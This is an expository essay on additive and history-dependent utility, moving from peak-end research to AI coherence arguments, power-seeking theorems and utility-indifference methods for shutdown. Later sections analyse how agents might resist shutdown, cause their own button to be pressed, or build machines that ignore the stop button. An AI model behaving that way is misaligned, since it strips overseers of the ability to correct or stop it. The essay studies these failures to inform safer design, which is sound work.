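In other experiments, people evaluate an experience that is already over. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) begin with a rule they call temporal monotonicity, under which adding painful moments to an experience makes it worse overall. A sum of momentary pains obeys this rule, but the peak-end rule, which averages the most intense moment and the last, does not. For discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8, the sum is 15 and the peak-end average is 8. Adding a final 4 raises the sum to 19 but lowers the average to 6. In an earlier study by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw such ratings judged the longer episode much less unpleasant.

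*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would act on judgements like these. In one trial, 32 students held a hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. These included 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, and 5 of the other 11. In a rerun without moment-by-moment ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

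Redelmeier and Kahneman found similar results in hospitals. They recorded patients' pain during two uncomfortable procedures, one of them colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The pain patients later remembered correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and longer procedures did not leave noticeably worse memories.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of a way to make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. For about half of the 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients had less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and rated the whole procedure slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

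The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over the following years, 53% of patients given the longer ending and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the longer ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes return rates as significantly higher, which is true only of the adjusted figure.

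The evidence that people neglect duration is firmer than the evidence that peaks and endings have a special role. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from this literature. The peak-end average correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.58, about as strongly as the plain average did, and the effect of duration was close to zero. The plain average ranks two episodes of the same length exactly as a sum would, so the two measures can disagree only when one episode lasts longer.

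Some studies have failed to find the peak-end rule. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that an excellent gift followed by a lesser one will please people less than the excellent gift alone, but no age group showed this effect. Research summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* found that average mood, weighted by duration, best predicted how people evaluated whole days, and that endings hardly mattered. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that peak and end effects in everyday well-being depend on how the question is worded. The rule seems to work best for short, intense episodes that people judge soon afterwards.

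### Models that let periods interact

Economists have built several alternatives to the discounted sum. In models of habit formation, people enjoy consumption relative to what they are used to:

U = Σ γᵗu(cₜ − hₜ)

Here cₜ is consumption in period t and hₜ is a habit level built from past consumption. Suppose the habit level is half of last year's spending and starts at 5. Spending 10 this year and 20 next year puts a person 5 and then 15 above the habit level. Spending 20 and then 10 puts them 15 above it and then level with it. Without discounting, the rising path gives higher total utility for any increasing u. If habits fade, the model also gives a reason to space treats out, since each treat raises the standard for the next.

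History augmentation handles habit formation easily, because adding one number to the state, the current habit level, lets the preferences be written as a sum of per-step rewards again. Anticipation is harder to include, because it depends on what a person expects to happen, and a record of the past does not supply that. Loewenstein and Prelec list two forms of it, savouring and dread, among the reasons people prefer outcomes that improve over time. The pleasure of looking forward to a dinner is an example.

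Other models treat risk across periods differently. One flip of a fair coin gives either a good year followed by a bad year or the reverse. A second coin flip gives either two good years or two bad years. Each year has the same chance of being good in both gambles, so any additive utility function gives them the same expected utility, which is u(good) + u(bad) if there is no discounting. Someone who prefers the first gamble is averse to correlation between periods. The economist Scott Richard analysed this attitude in 1975 under the name multivariate risk aversion.

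A cautious agent whose utility is the square root of its total value ranks guaranteed histories by their sum, but it still prefers one good year and one bad year to an even chance of two good years or two bad ones. If a good year adds 50 to the total and a bad year adds 0, the mixed years have a utility of about 7.1, while the gamble has an expected utility of 5.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's 1989 model addresses another restriction. In a discounted sum, the curvature of u determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary from year to year. These are different attitudes, and someone might hate gambling but not mind a few lean years before some rich ones. Epstein and Zin gave each attitude its own parameter:

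Vₜ = [(1 − γ)cₜ^ρ + γ(E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

Vₜ is the value of everything from period t onwards, and E is the average over what might happen next. A higher ρ, up to 1, means a greater willingness to shift consumption between periods. A lower α means more aversion to risk. When α and ρ are equal, the model ranks prospects as a discounted sum would.

When ρ and α differ, the value of a gamble depends on when a person learns how it turned out, even if the news can't change anything they do. Let γ = 0.5, ρ = 1 and α = −1. Consumption will be 2 next year and then, depending on a coin flip, either 2 or 6 in every later year. The prospect from next year onwards is worth 2.67 if the person learns the result next year, but only 2.5 if they learn it a year later.

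The possible consumption histories and their probabilities are identical in the two cases, so any utility function over those histories gives both cases the same expected utility. Keeping track of more of what the person consumed can't turn these preferences into a sum of rewards, as it can for habit formation. The designer would have to give up expected utility over consumption histories as well as additivity.

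### Does the shape of a life matter?

In his 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that a life can be better because its moments are better arranged. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and rises to success and contentment with one that begins well and declines. Even if the two contain equal amounts of momentary well-being, most people think the rising life is better.

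Giving later years more weight doesn't save the sum, as another of Velleman's examples shows. Two people each endure ten troubled years of marriage and then enjoy equally happy years. One divorces, finds happiness with someone else, and regards the first ten years as a dead loss. The other stays, and the troubles become the foundation of a happy marriage. If the years match in momentary well-being, the two lives have the same total under any set of weights. Velleman thinks the second is better because of how the later events relate to the earlier ones.

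One could respond that the years don't really match. Knowing that an old struggle was worthwhile may make the later years better in themselves, and a score for those years can include that. This is a reasonable defence of separability, and it handles many everyday cases, such as meals that are less enjoyable because they repeat yesterday's. But if the score for each year may depend on every other year, separability no longer rules anything out, and it can't support a method that considers only the present.

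In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome identifies a different problem with treating times as separable, which concerns survival. Suppose the value of each moment depends only on how well off the people alive at that moment are. One person who lives for 80 years then contributes the same value as two people who live for 40 years each, one after the other, at the same level of well-being. Evaluating each moment separately therefore leaves out the good of one person's life continuing. Broome concludes that times are not separable. Someone who considers these two cases equally good can keep separability, but has to deny that a long life has any value beyond the value of its moments.

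Velleman stipulates what each life contains, so his judgements don't rest on any factual error. The cold-water choices differ because, on average, the students said the longer trial had involved less discomfort overall, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Most of them could tell which trial was longer but made little use of that knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the warming water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead, and they call choosing the longer trial a mistake.

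Accepting thirty seconds of mild discomfort for a better memory could still be reasonable, because the memory may last for years. However, none of the students gave this reason, and someone who values the memory can add it to the sum as a later benefit. In medicine the benefit may be larger, because a patient with a less unpleasant memory might be more willing to return for screening.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain when doing so makes patients judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage argues that extending a painful procedure without telling the patient fails to respect the patient's autonomy. Telling the patient might weaken the effect, but nobody has established whether it does. Kahneman and colleagues point out that informed consent can give conflicting answers. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but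 patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one again.

A designer can at least test whether people keep a preference after both options are accurately described to them. Velleman's preference for the rising life passes because his example stipulates an accurate description of both lives. Spreading treats across several weekends probably passes too, since it involves no mistake about what will happen. The preference about the order of the French and Greek dinners is more doubtful, because drawing attention to the sequence was enough to change it. The cold-water choice probably fails, but the experiment did not test this by telling people that the first 60 seconds of both trials were the same and letting them choose again.

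### People who discount at different rates

A group might not have a constant discount factor even if each of its members does. Suppose two people value money equally, but one has a daily discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Averaging their weights for today and the next three days gives 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, so no single discount factor fits. The pair would take 10 today over 13 tomorrow, since 13 × 0.70 is 9.1. But they would take 13 in eleven days over 10 in ten days, because by then almost all the remaining weight comes from the person with the 0.9 discount factor.

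The pair's preference is still a sum over periods, but it isn't stationary, which causes trouble for an agent that acts on it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses the example of a person torn between work and play. The same numbers fit two people, Alice and Bob, who share a household robot. Each day the robot either plays with Alice or works for Bob. Alice gets 0.5 from each day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5. Bob gets 0.3 from each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot adds up their discounted totals.

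| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the robot repeats the calculation each day, it gets the same answer every time and never starts working, which is the worst plan in the table.

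Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and today's ranking of tomorrow's options always matches the ranking made tomorrow. Suppose also that the group's preferences take everyone into account, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. If none of these preferences may depend on the past, they can meet all the conditions only when everyone has the same discount factor.

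The argument starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the group's value must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values, with the same weights, w₁ and w₂, in every state. Value one step into the future is multiplied by a discount factor, which is γ₁ for Alice, γ₂ for Bob and γ for the group. Discounting each member's value and then taking the weighted sum must give the same result as taking the weighted sum and then discounting it by γ. The two results agree for every possible future only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. Neither weight is zero, so all three discount factors must be equal.

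History augmentation solves the problem. The robot gives each person a starting weight of 1 and multiplies it by that person's discount factor every day. On the second day, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the robot keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number per person, or only the date if the discount factors never change.

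This consistency disadvantages Alice, whose weight after ten days is about 0.3% of Bob's, although she may want to play on the eleventh day as much as she did on the first. In effect, the robot always acts on the preferences people had on day one, and Pitis objects that later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. As a compromise, he proposes historical discounting, in which the robot gradually shifts from the old weights back towards the original ones or towards whatever people want now. The robot then keeps most of the value of its first plan but does not follow it forever.

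Another solution would be to use one discount factor for everybody. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct one but leaves the question open. Unless Alice and Bob already agree, using a single factor would override how at least one of them weighs the future.

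## Do arguments about coherent, power-seeking agents assume additive utility?

Some arguments that advanced AI systems will be coherent and seek power assume additive utility, and others don't. An agent can stick to its plans without additive preferences. The usual argument that incoherent agents waste their resources assumes that only the final outcome matters, which is a stronger assumption than additivity. The best-known theorems about power-seeking use a discounted sum, and without it their conclusion can become much stronger or no longer hold.

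### Sticking to a plan

An agent is consistent over time if it carries out its own plan when nothing unexpected happens. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) studied a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can revise the plan at any moment. The person maximises a weighted total of utility, where each date's weight depends on how far away it is.

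Suppose a person gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4, and the utility of a day is the logarithm of the amount consumed. The best plan divides a stock of 19 units in proportion to the weights, into 10, 5 and 4. On the second day, that day has a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of 0.5, so the person divides the remaining 9 units into 6 and 3 instead of the planned 5 and 4. The person's preferences are additive on both days, but those on the second day conflict with those on the first.

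Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance from the present, a person is sure to keep to the plan only if the weights are exponential. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the person divides a stock of 7 into 4, 2 and 1, and on the second day still wants to divide the remaining 3 into 2 and 1. The conflict also disappears if the weights are attached to calendar dates. Someone who gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 will still want to divide 9 units into 5 and 4 on Tuesday. Pitis's household robot became consistent in the same way, by keeping track of the date.

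Strotz says that a person who foresees a change of mind can either remove the later choice, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that their later self will follow.

Preferences that are not additive can be consistent. The diner who likes variety plans fish for the first day and pasta for the second, and still wants pasta after eating the fish. More generally, suppose an agent always ranks its next moves by the utility of the whole history, including the part that has already happened. If another continuation later ranked above the rest of its plan, including that continuation from the start would have made a better plan, so the original plan was not the best one. This holds whether or not the utility is a sum.

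Donaldson and Johnsen (1985), in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*, worked out which preferences are time consistent when the future is uncertain. Under such preferences, what a person wants may depend on what they consumed in the past, but not on what they would have consumed if events had gone differently. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite this work as showing that time consistency alone does not imply expected utility. It therefore does not imply additive utility either.

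### Risks that did not come true

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents who also take account of what might have happened. In one example, a mother has a single treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. Her daughter wins the toss. If the mother considered only the remaining possibilities, she would want to flip again after every toss and would never hand over the treat. Instead, she gives it to her daughter, because her son has already had his chance.

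The economist Peter Hammond had proved a theorem that seems to rule out consistent agents that don't maximise expected utility. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a version of it. In this version, an agent must maximise expected utility if it meets two conditions. Its plans must always follow one continuous ranking of gambles, which places better chances of better prizes higher. Its choice at each point must also ignore every part of the decision tree that it can no longer reach, a condition called consequentialism. Machina replies that consequentialism already contains the kind of separability that such agents reject, so the theorem doesn't show that rejecting it makes them inconsistent.

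Gul and Lantto think this reply allows too much. They argue that the option that was best at the start should still be among the best if it remains available and the agent has gained no new options. For a consistent agent of the kind in Hammond's theorem, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which implies that an agent indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. The mother violates betweenness because she prefers the coin flip to either of two equally good alternatives. Gul and Lantto treat such cases as questions of fairness in allocating something indivisible, and as less relevant to a theory of risk.

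Betweenness also determines whether an agent can plan backwards from the end, as algorithms based on a Bellman equation do. Gul and Lantto describe a commuter with two equally good plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. To plan for rain and sun separately, the commuter must consider it just as good to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny. This condition is separability between possible events, whereas additivity over time requires separability between periods.

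The mother's preferences fit expected utility if the history records how she allocated the treat, since "the daughter wins a fair coin flip" can then have a higher utility than "the daughter gets the treat outright". But such a history has to record what could have happened as well as what did. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a different defence of agents that appear to do badly by their own standards. It argues that if an agent values a gamble in its own right, and not just for its possible outcomes, the agent's choices don't show that it is irrational.

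### When is going in circles a loss?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with the same goods but less money. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses an example from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer with an onion pizza pays a cent to exchange it for a pineapple one, another cent to exchange pineapple for mushroom, and a third to exchange mushroom for pineapple. The last two trades can repeat forever. After 100 rounds of these two trades, the customer has the same pineapple pizza and $2 less.

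This is a loss if the customer cares only about money and which pizza they end up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, so each cent buys entertainment. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary case. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, but the airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

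An agent with additive utility can still gain by paying to go in circles. If each exchange gives the agent three cents' worth of fun and costs one cent, 100 exchanges add up to a gain of $2. The simulated bicycle that circled to collect the same bonus was also maximising a sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's path-obliviousness rules out such gains because only the start and end states count, so paying to go round a loop is always a loss. The money pump argument therefore relies on a much more restrictive assumption than additivity.

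That assumption fits a trader who will sell everything at the end of the day, but not a preference about how events unfold. Byrnes's example is wanting humans to remain in control. A machine that seized control and later gave it back would violate that preference, but would satisfy a preference for humans to be in control eventually.

### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used preferences over histories to argue that coherence doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. For any fixed rule for choosing actions, we can define a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent does what the rule prescribes given the history so far, and 0 for any other step. Over ten steps, following the rule earns 10 and departing from it earns at most 9. Even a robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function.

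This utility function is a sum of history-based rewards, so additivity alone places no limit on how an agent behaves.

The construction needs a small repair if runs can vary in length. Suppose the rule is to work for two steps and accept shutdown at the third, which earns a total of 3. An agent that resists shutdown earns nothing for the third step, but it can then earn 1 for each of the next seven steps, for a total of 9. Even a utility function designed to justify accepting shutdown can therefore reward survival, because longer runs have more terms to add up. To make accepting shutdown the best choice, the reward must stay at zero after the agent first departs from the rule.

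Shah's conclusion allows that intelligent systems might still have goals and be dangerous. But an argument for this needs a separate premise about what the systems care about, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not supply one.

Grace replies that the axioms can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others without ruling any out. Grace also argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. An observer may be able to invent a preference that makes the behaviour look sensible, but that doesn't help an agent whose own preferences conflict.

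Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The assistant now pays $6 for more limited access than $5 would have bought. This may not be a mistake, since the assistant may enjoy talking to the salesperson. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both it and its designers have a reason to change how it chooses. It may also lose out to competitors that waste less.

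Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up with preferences similar to its old ones. If it used to trade each red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. It probably wouldn't start wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Since it would waste less, it would also pursue its aims more forcefully. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

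The pressure Grace describes acts on conflicts between preferences, and a preference about histories need not conflict with any other. As she points out, an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to stop. The diner has no reason to stop wanting variety either. Her argument therefore implies that an agent's existing preferences will become more coherent, whether they are about outcomes or conduct.

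Training could itself make a system care about outcomes. If developers score a system only on whether it completes a task, training will tend to remove circling, because circling wastes time and money that the system could have used on the task. This is a good reason to expect such systems to focus on outcomes, but it depends on what developers reward. Scoring a system on whether it follows instructions along the way would encourage different behaviour.

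### Do the coherence theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. AI safety researchers often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley examined the commonly cited theorems and concluded that none of them proves that failing to maximise expected utility carries this risk.

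The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies its axioms, but it doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating them. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

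There are also money-pump arguments for the axioms themselves, and Thornley focuses on the one for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and adding or subtracting a dollar from either wouldn't give it one. It can take the egg now, or move on to a choice between the album and the same egg with a $1 fee. Its preferences allow it to move on and then pay for the egg, which would waste a dollar.

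Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the free egg, the agent therefore takes the album. It avoids the loss without acting against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg with the fee to the album.

This rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past, as the mother's do in Machina's example. Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, objects that the free egg should not matter at the second choice because it is no longer available. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is describing what rationality requires, while the argument about AI needs a prediction of what advanced systems will do. That seems right, since a system could follow the rule even if philosophers disapproved of it. But Thornley's reply doesn't show that training will produce systems that follow the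 rule.

Shah has pointed out that a simple coherence theorem does exist. If the amount an agent would pay to move from one situation to another depends only on those two situations, and no loop of moves can extract money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepts this, but avoiding circular preferences is much less demanding than maximising expected utility. Shah's theorem also assumes that the agent's past does not affect what it would pay, whereas under Thornley's rule it does.

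### Where the sum enters the power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to derive power-seeking from the structure of an agent's environment. They argued that an agent with more options can do well under more goals, so most goals should favour keeping options open. Being shut down leaves an agent with almost no options.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that their model counts how often a course of action visits each state, with later visits discounted. The value of the course of action is each state's reward multiplied by its discounted number of visits, summed over all states.

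This is the discounted sum in another form, and it discards some information about order. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can spend one step in state A and then stay in B forever, or spend one step in B and then stay in A forever. If the agent reaches the first of these states one step from now, the first option gives A a count of 0.5 and B a count of 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is also 0.5. The second option gives the same two counts, so no reward function can distinguish between the options, even if the agent cares which state comes last.

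Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to obtain reward from that state onward, across the possible reward functions. They exclude the present reward and rescale the total so that it stays finite. If the agent must move to one final state with a random reward between 0 and 1, the power is 0.5. If it can choose between two such states, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger reward.

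Turner later asked what happens without the discounted sum. In his example, an agent sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. Suppose the image has four pixels and the run lasts 50 steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 at the first step, it is effectively shut down, and the image never changes again. After any other first move, it can keep flipping pixels until the end.

A utility function assigns a number to each history. The theorem compares the goals produced by reassigning those numbers to the histories in every possible order, and it concerns how many of these goals make it better to flip pixel 2 first than pixel 1. If no two histories have the same number, which flip is better under a given goal depends on which of the two can lead to the history with the highest number.

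**Utility over observations.** Suppose the utility depends only on the images the agent sees. Flipping pixel 1 leads to a single history, in which the image stays the same. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 more moves with four choices each. Every sequence of moves produces a different sequence of images, so there are 4⁴⁹ possible histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Only one of every 4⁴⁹ + 1 reorderings assigns the highest number to the shutdown history. With a 100 × 100 image, flipping pixel 2 leaves 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories, so the tendency is even stronger.

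**Utility over observations and actions.** Now suppose utility also depends on the agent's actions. After flipping pixel 1, the agent can still choose a pixel at each step, although its choices have no effect on the image. That gives 4⁴⁹ histories, as many as after flipping pixel 2. Each of these two moves therefore wins in half of the reorderings, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. Shutdown wins a quarter of the time against the other three first moves together, but only because it is one of four moves.

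Finally, suppose the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards over states, stays in its final state forever, and has a discount factor γ close to 1. The final state's reward then outweighs all earlier rewards. Flipping pixel 1 leads to one final state. Turner counts all 16 possible images as final states after flipping pixel 2, but only 8 can be reached, because 50 flips always leave an even number of pixels different from the starting image. Surviving is therefore better in 8 of 9 reorderings.

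| What the utility depends on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | 4⁴⁹ histories | 4⁴⁹ histories | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 history | 4⁴⁹ histories | Almost all |
| State rewards, γ close to 1 | 1 final state | 8 final states | 8/9 |

Dropping additivity strengthens the tendency to avoid shutdown in one case and removes it in another because it changes how many separate chances each move has of leading to the highest utility. A sum over states gives nearly the same value to histories that end in the same state. Without that restriction, each history the agent can distinguish has a separate chance of receiving the highest utility. Nearly all the extra chances come from histories in which the agent survives if utility depends only on images, but shutdown offers just as many if utility also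 depends on actions.

The moderate result for sums also depends on the discount factor γ and the time horizon. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters. Each move leads to one next state, so the result is an even split. If the agent adds up its rewards over 50 steps and then stops, the tendency to survive can be very strong. Suppose every combination of image, time and alive-or-dead status has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The shutdown history totals 25 on average. An agent that flips pixel 2 and then always moves to the best of the four available images averages 0.5 + 49 × 0.8 = 39.7, so survival almost always yields more total reward.

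The count also depends on how the designer describes the problem, which can change without changing what anyone wants from the agent. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises 4⁴⁹ to 4⁹⁹ but leaves the number of final images at 8. Displaying the agent's last action in the corner of each image makes the second row of the table match the first, because shutdown no longer produces only one sequence of observations.

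### What do the counts say about a trained system?

Thorstad raises three objections to using the 2021 theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. Power in the theorems means being well placed to obtain reward, whatever the reward is for. An agent that wants to save whales has more power in this sense when it is better placed to save them. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but did not prove it. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

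This objection shows that catastrophe does not follow directly from the theorems. It is less reassuring about resistance to shutdown, because a system that resists correction is a problem even if it never tries to take over.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and it only does something like counting sheep there. In the four-pixel example with a patient agent, a Dreamland of 100 states would contain the highest reward in 100 of 108 reorderings. Most agents would therefore choose to go there, by the logic of the theorems.

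One response is to accept this, in which case designers can make shutdown attractive just by adding states. The other is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same. Thorstad finds the second response more plausible, but it also undermines the original count, which treats every state as equally likely to be the best. A count of states is informative only if the agent's goals distinguish between them.

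The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most reorderings of those values favour avoiding shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Swapping that 3 with the value of a state in another room would make the agent go to that room instead.

The theorems could still matter if the agent might easily have had other values. Thorstad doubts this too, using the example of a person who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who assigns these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the possible reorderings, but three-quarters is not a sensible estimate of the chance that the person will commit a crime, because upbringing doesn't assign values by shuffling them. Training an AI doesn't assign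 values that way either.

This is a decisive objection to reading "most permutations" as "most trained systems". Thorstad goes further, arguing that a highly capable system would need far less than perfect moral learning to prefer being shut down to disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about training, and the model supports it no more than it supports the opposite. Part of his evidence that language models understand such matters is an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a goal over many steps.

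Turner has also become critical of this line of work. In 2023 he said his analysis of utility functions over histories was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He argued that reward during training changes a network's parameters but need not become its goal. The theorems also assume optimal policies, which real systems don't follow.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in a 2022 paper. Their argument covers decision-makers that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing some parameter. For a trained system, that parameter might be its training data or its reward function. Researchers could vary these and measure how often the resulting systems accept shutdown, instead of weighting every reordering of a utility function equally.

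## Do methods for accepting shutdown and correction need a per-step sum?

Most methods for making an agent accept shutdown don't need a per-step sum. But several rely on value functions, which work only if the state records every part of the past that the agent cares about. The oldest method compensates the agent for what it loses when someone presses its stop button. This method works for any utility over histories, but it can fail badly when the compensation depends only on the present situation.

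### Paying for what shutdown costs

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. It would give up almost 10 units to prevent a press that was otherwise certain. If the designers instead award 15 units for shutdown, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its operators panic and press it.

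In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved versions of both results. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again.

The method they studied, utility indifference, sets the award equal to the loss. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility, U_S a utility that favours shutting down, and a₁ the agent's first action. The combined utility is

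U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

with the compensation

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

If the chance of a press after a₁ is p, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p)E[U_N | no press, a₁] + p(E[U_S | press, a₁] + f(a₁)) = E[U_N | no press, a₁]

The chance p has dropped out, so the agent won't give up anything just to change it. The compensation also doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press the agent still does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

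This derivation does not add up rewards. Soares and colleagues define utility over the first action, the observation and the second action together. An earlier version of the idea, Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), assigns utilities to whole possible worlds and calculates the compensation separately for each group of worlds with the same history up to the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) defines rewards on complete histories and treats a sum of per-step rewards as a special case. Soares and colleagues note that in runs with many steps, the agent needs a correction for every partial history.

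The method has two serious faults, and neither comes from additivity. One is that the agent values each action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a fair coin gives it 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent also gets 10 in compensation after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds it.

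The other fault is that the agent won't accept even a tiny loss to make the machines it builds obey the stop button. If it writes software for heavy construction equipment, for example, the equipment may ignore the button. That makes shutdown worse, but the compensation rises to cover the difference.

### When the state leaves out the record

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if it runs on all three days and 0 otherwise, and someone may press its shutdown button after day two. By stopping then, the machine loses 1 if it has run on both days and nothing if it has already missed one.

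If the designer calculates the compensation from a state that shows only the date, both machines receive the same amount. With half of the machines in each condition, the average loss is 0.5.

| Record after day two | Utility of continuing | Utility of shutdown, with compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 1 | 0.5 | Resists shutdown |
| Broken | 0 | 0.5 | Seeks shutdown |

An additive utility would avoid this problem. If each day of running were worth one third, both machines would lose one third by stopping, and the date would be enough to calculate the compensation.

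The averaged compensation also weakens the machine's incentive to keep its record unbroken before the press. If the chance of a press is 80%, keeping the record unbroken raises the machine's expected utility from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. With the correct compensation, the gain is 1. A machine that would have to give up 0.3 in utility to keep running might therefore let its record lapse.

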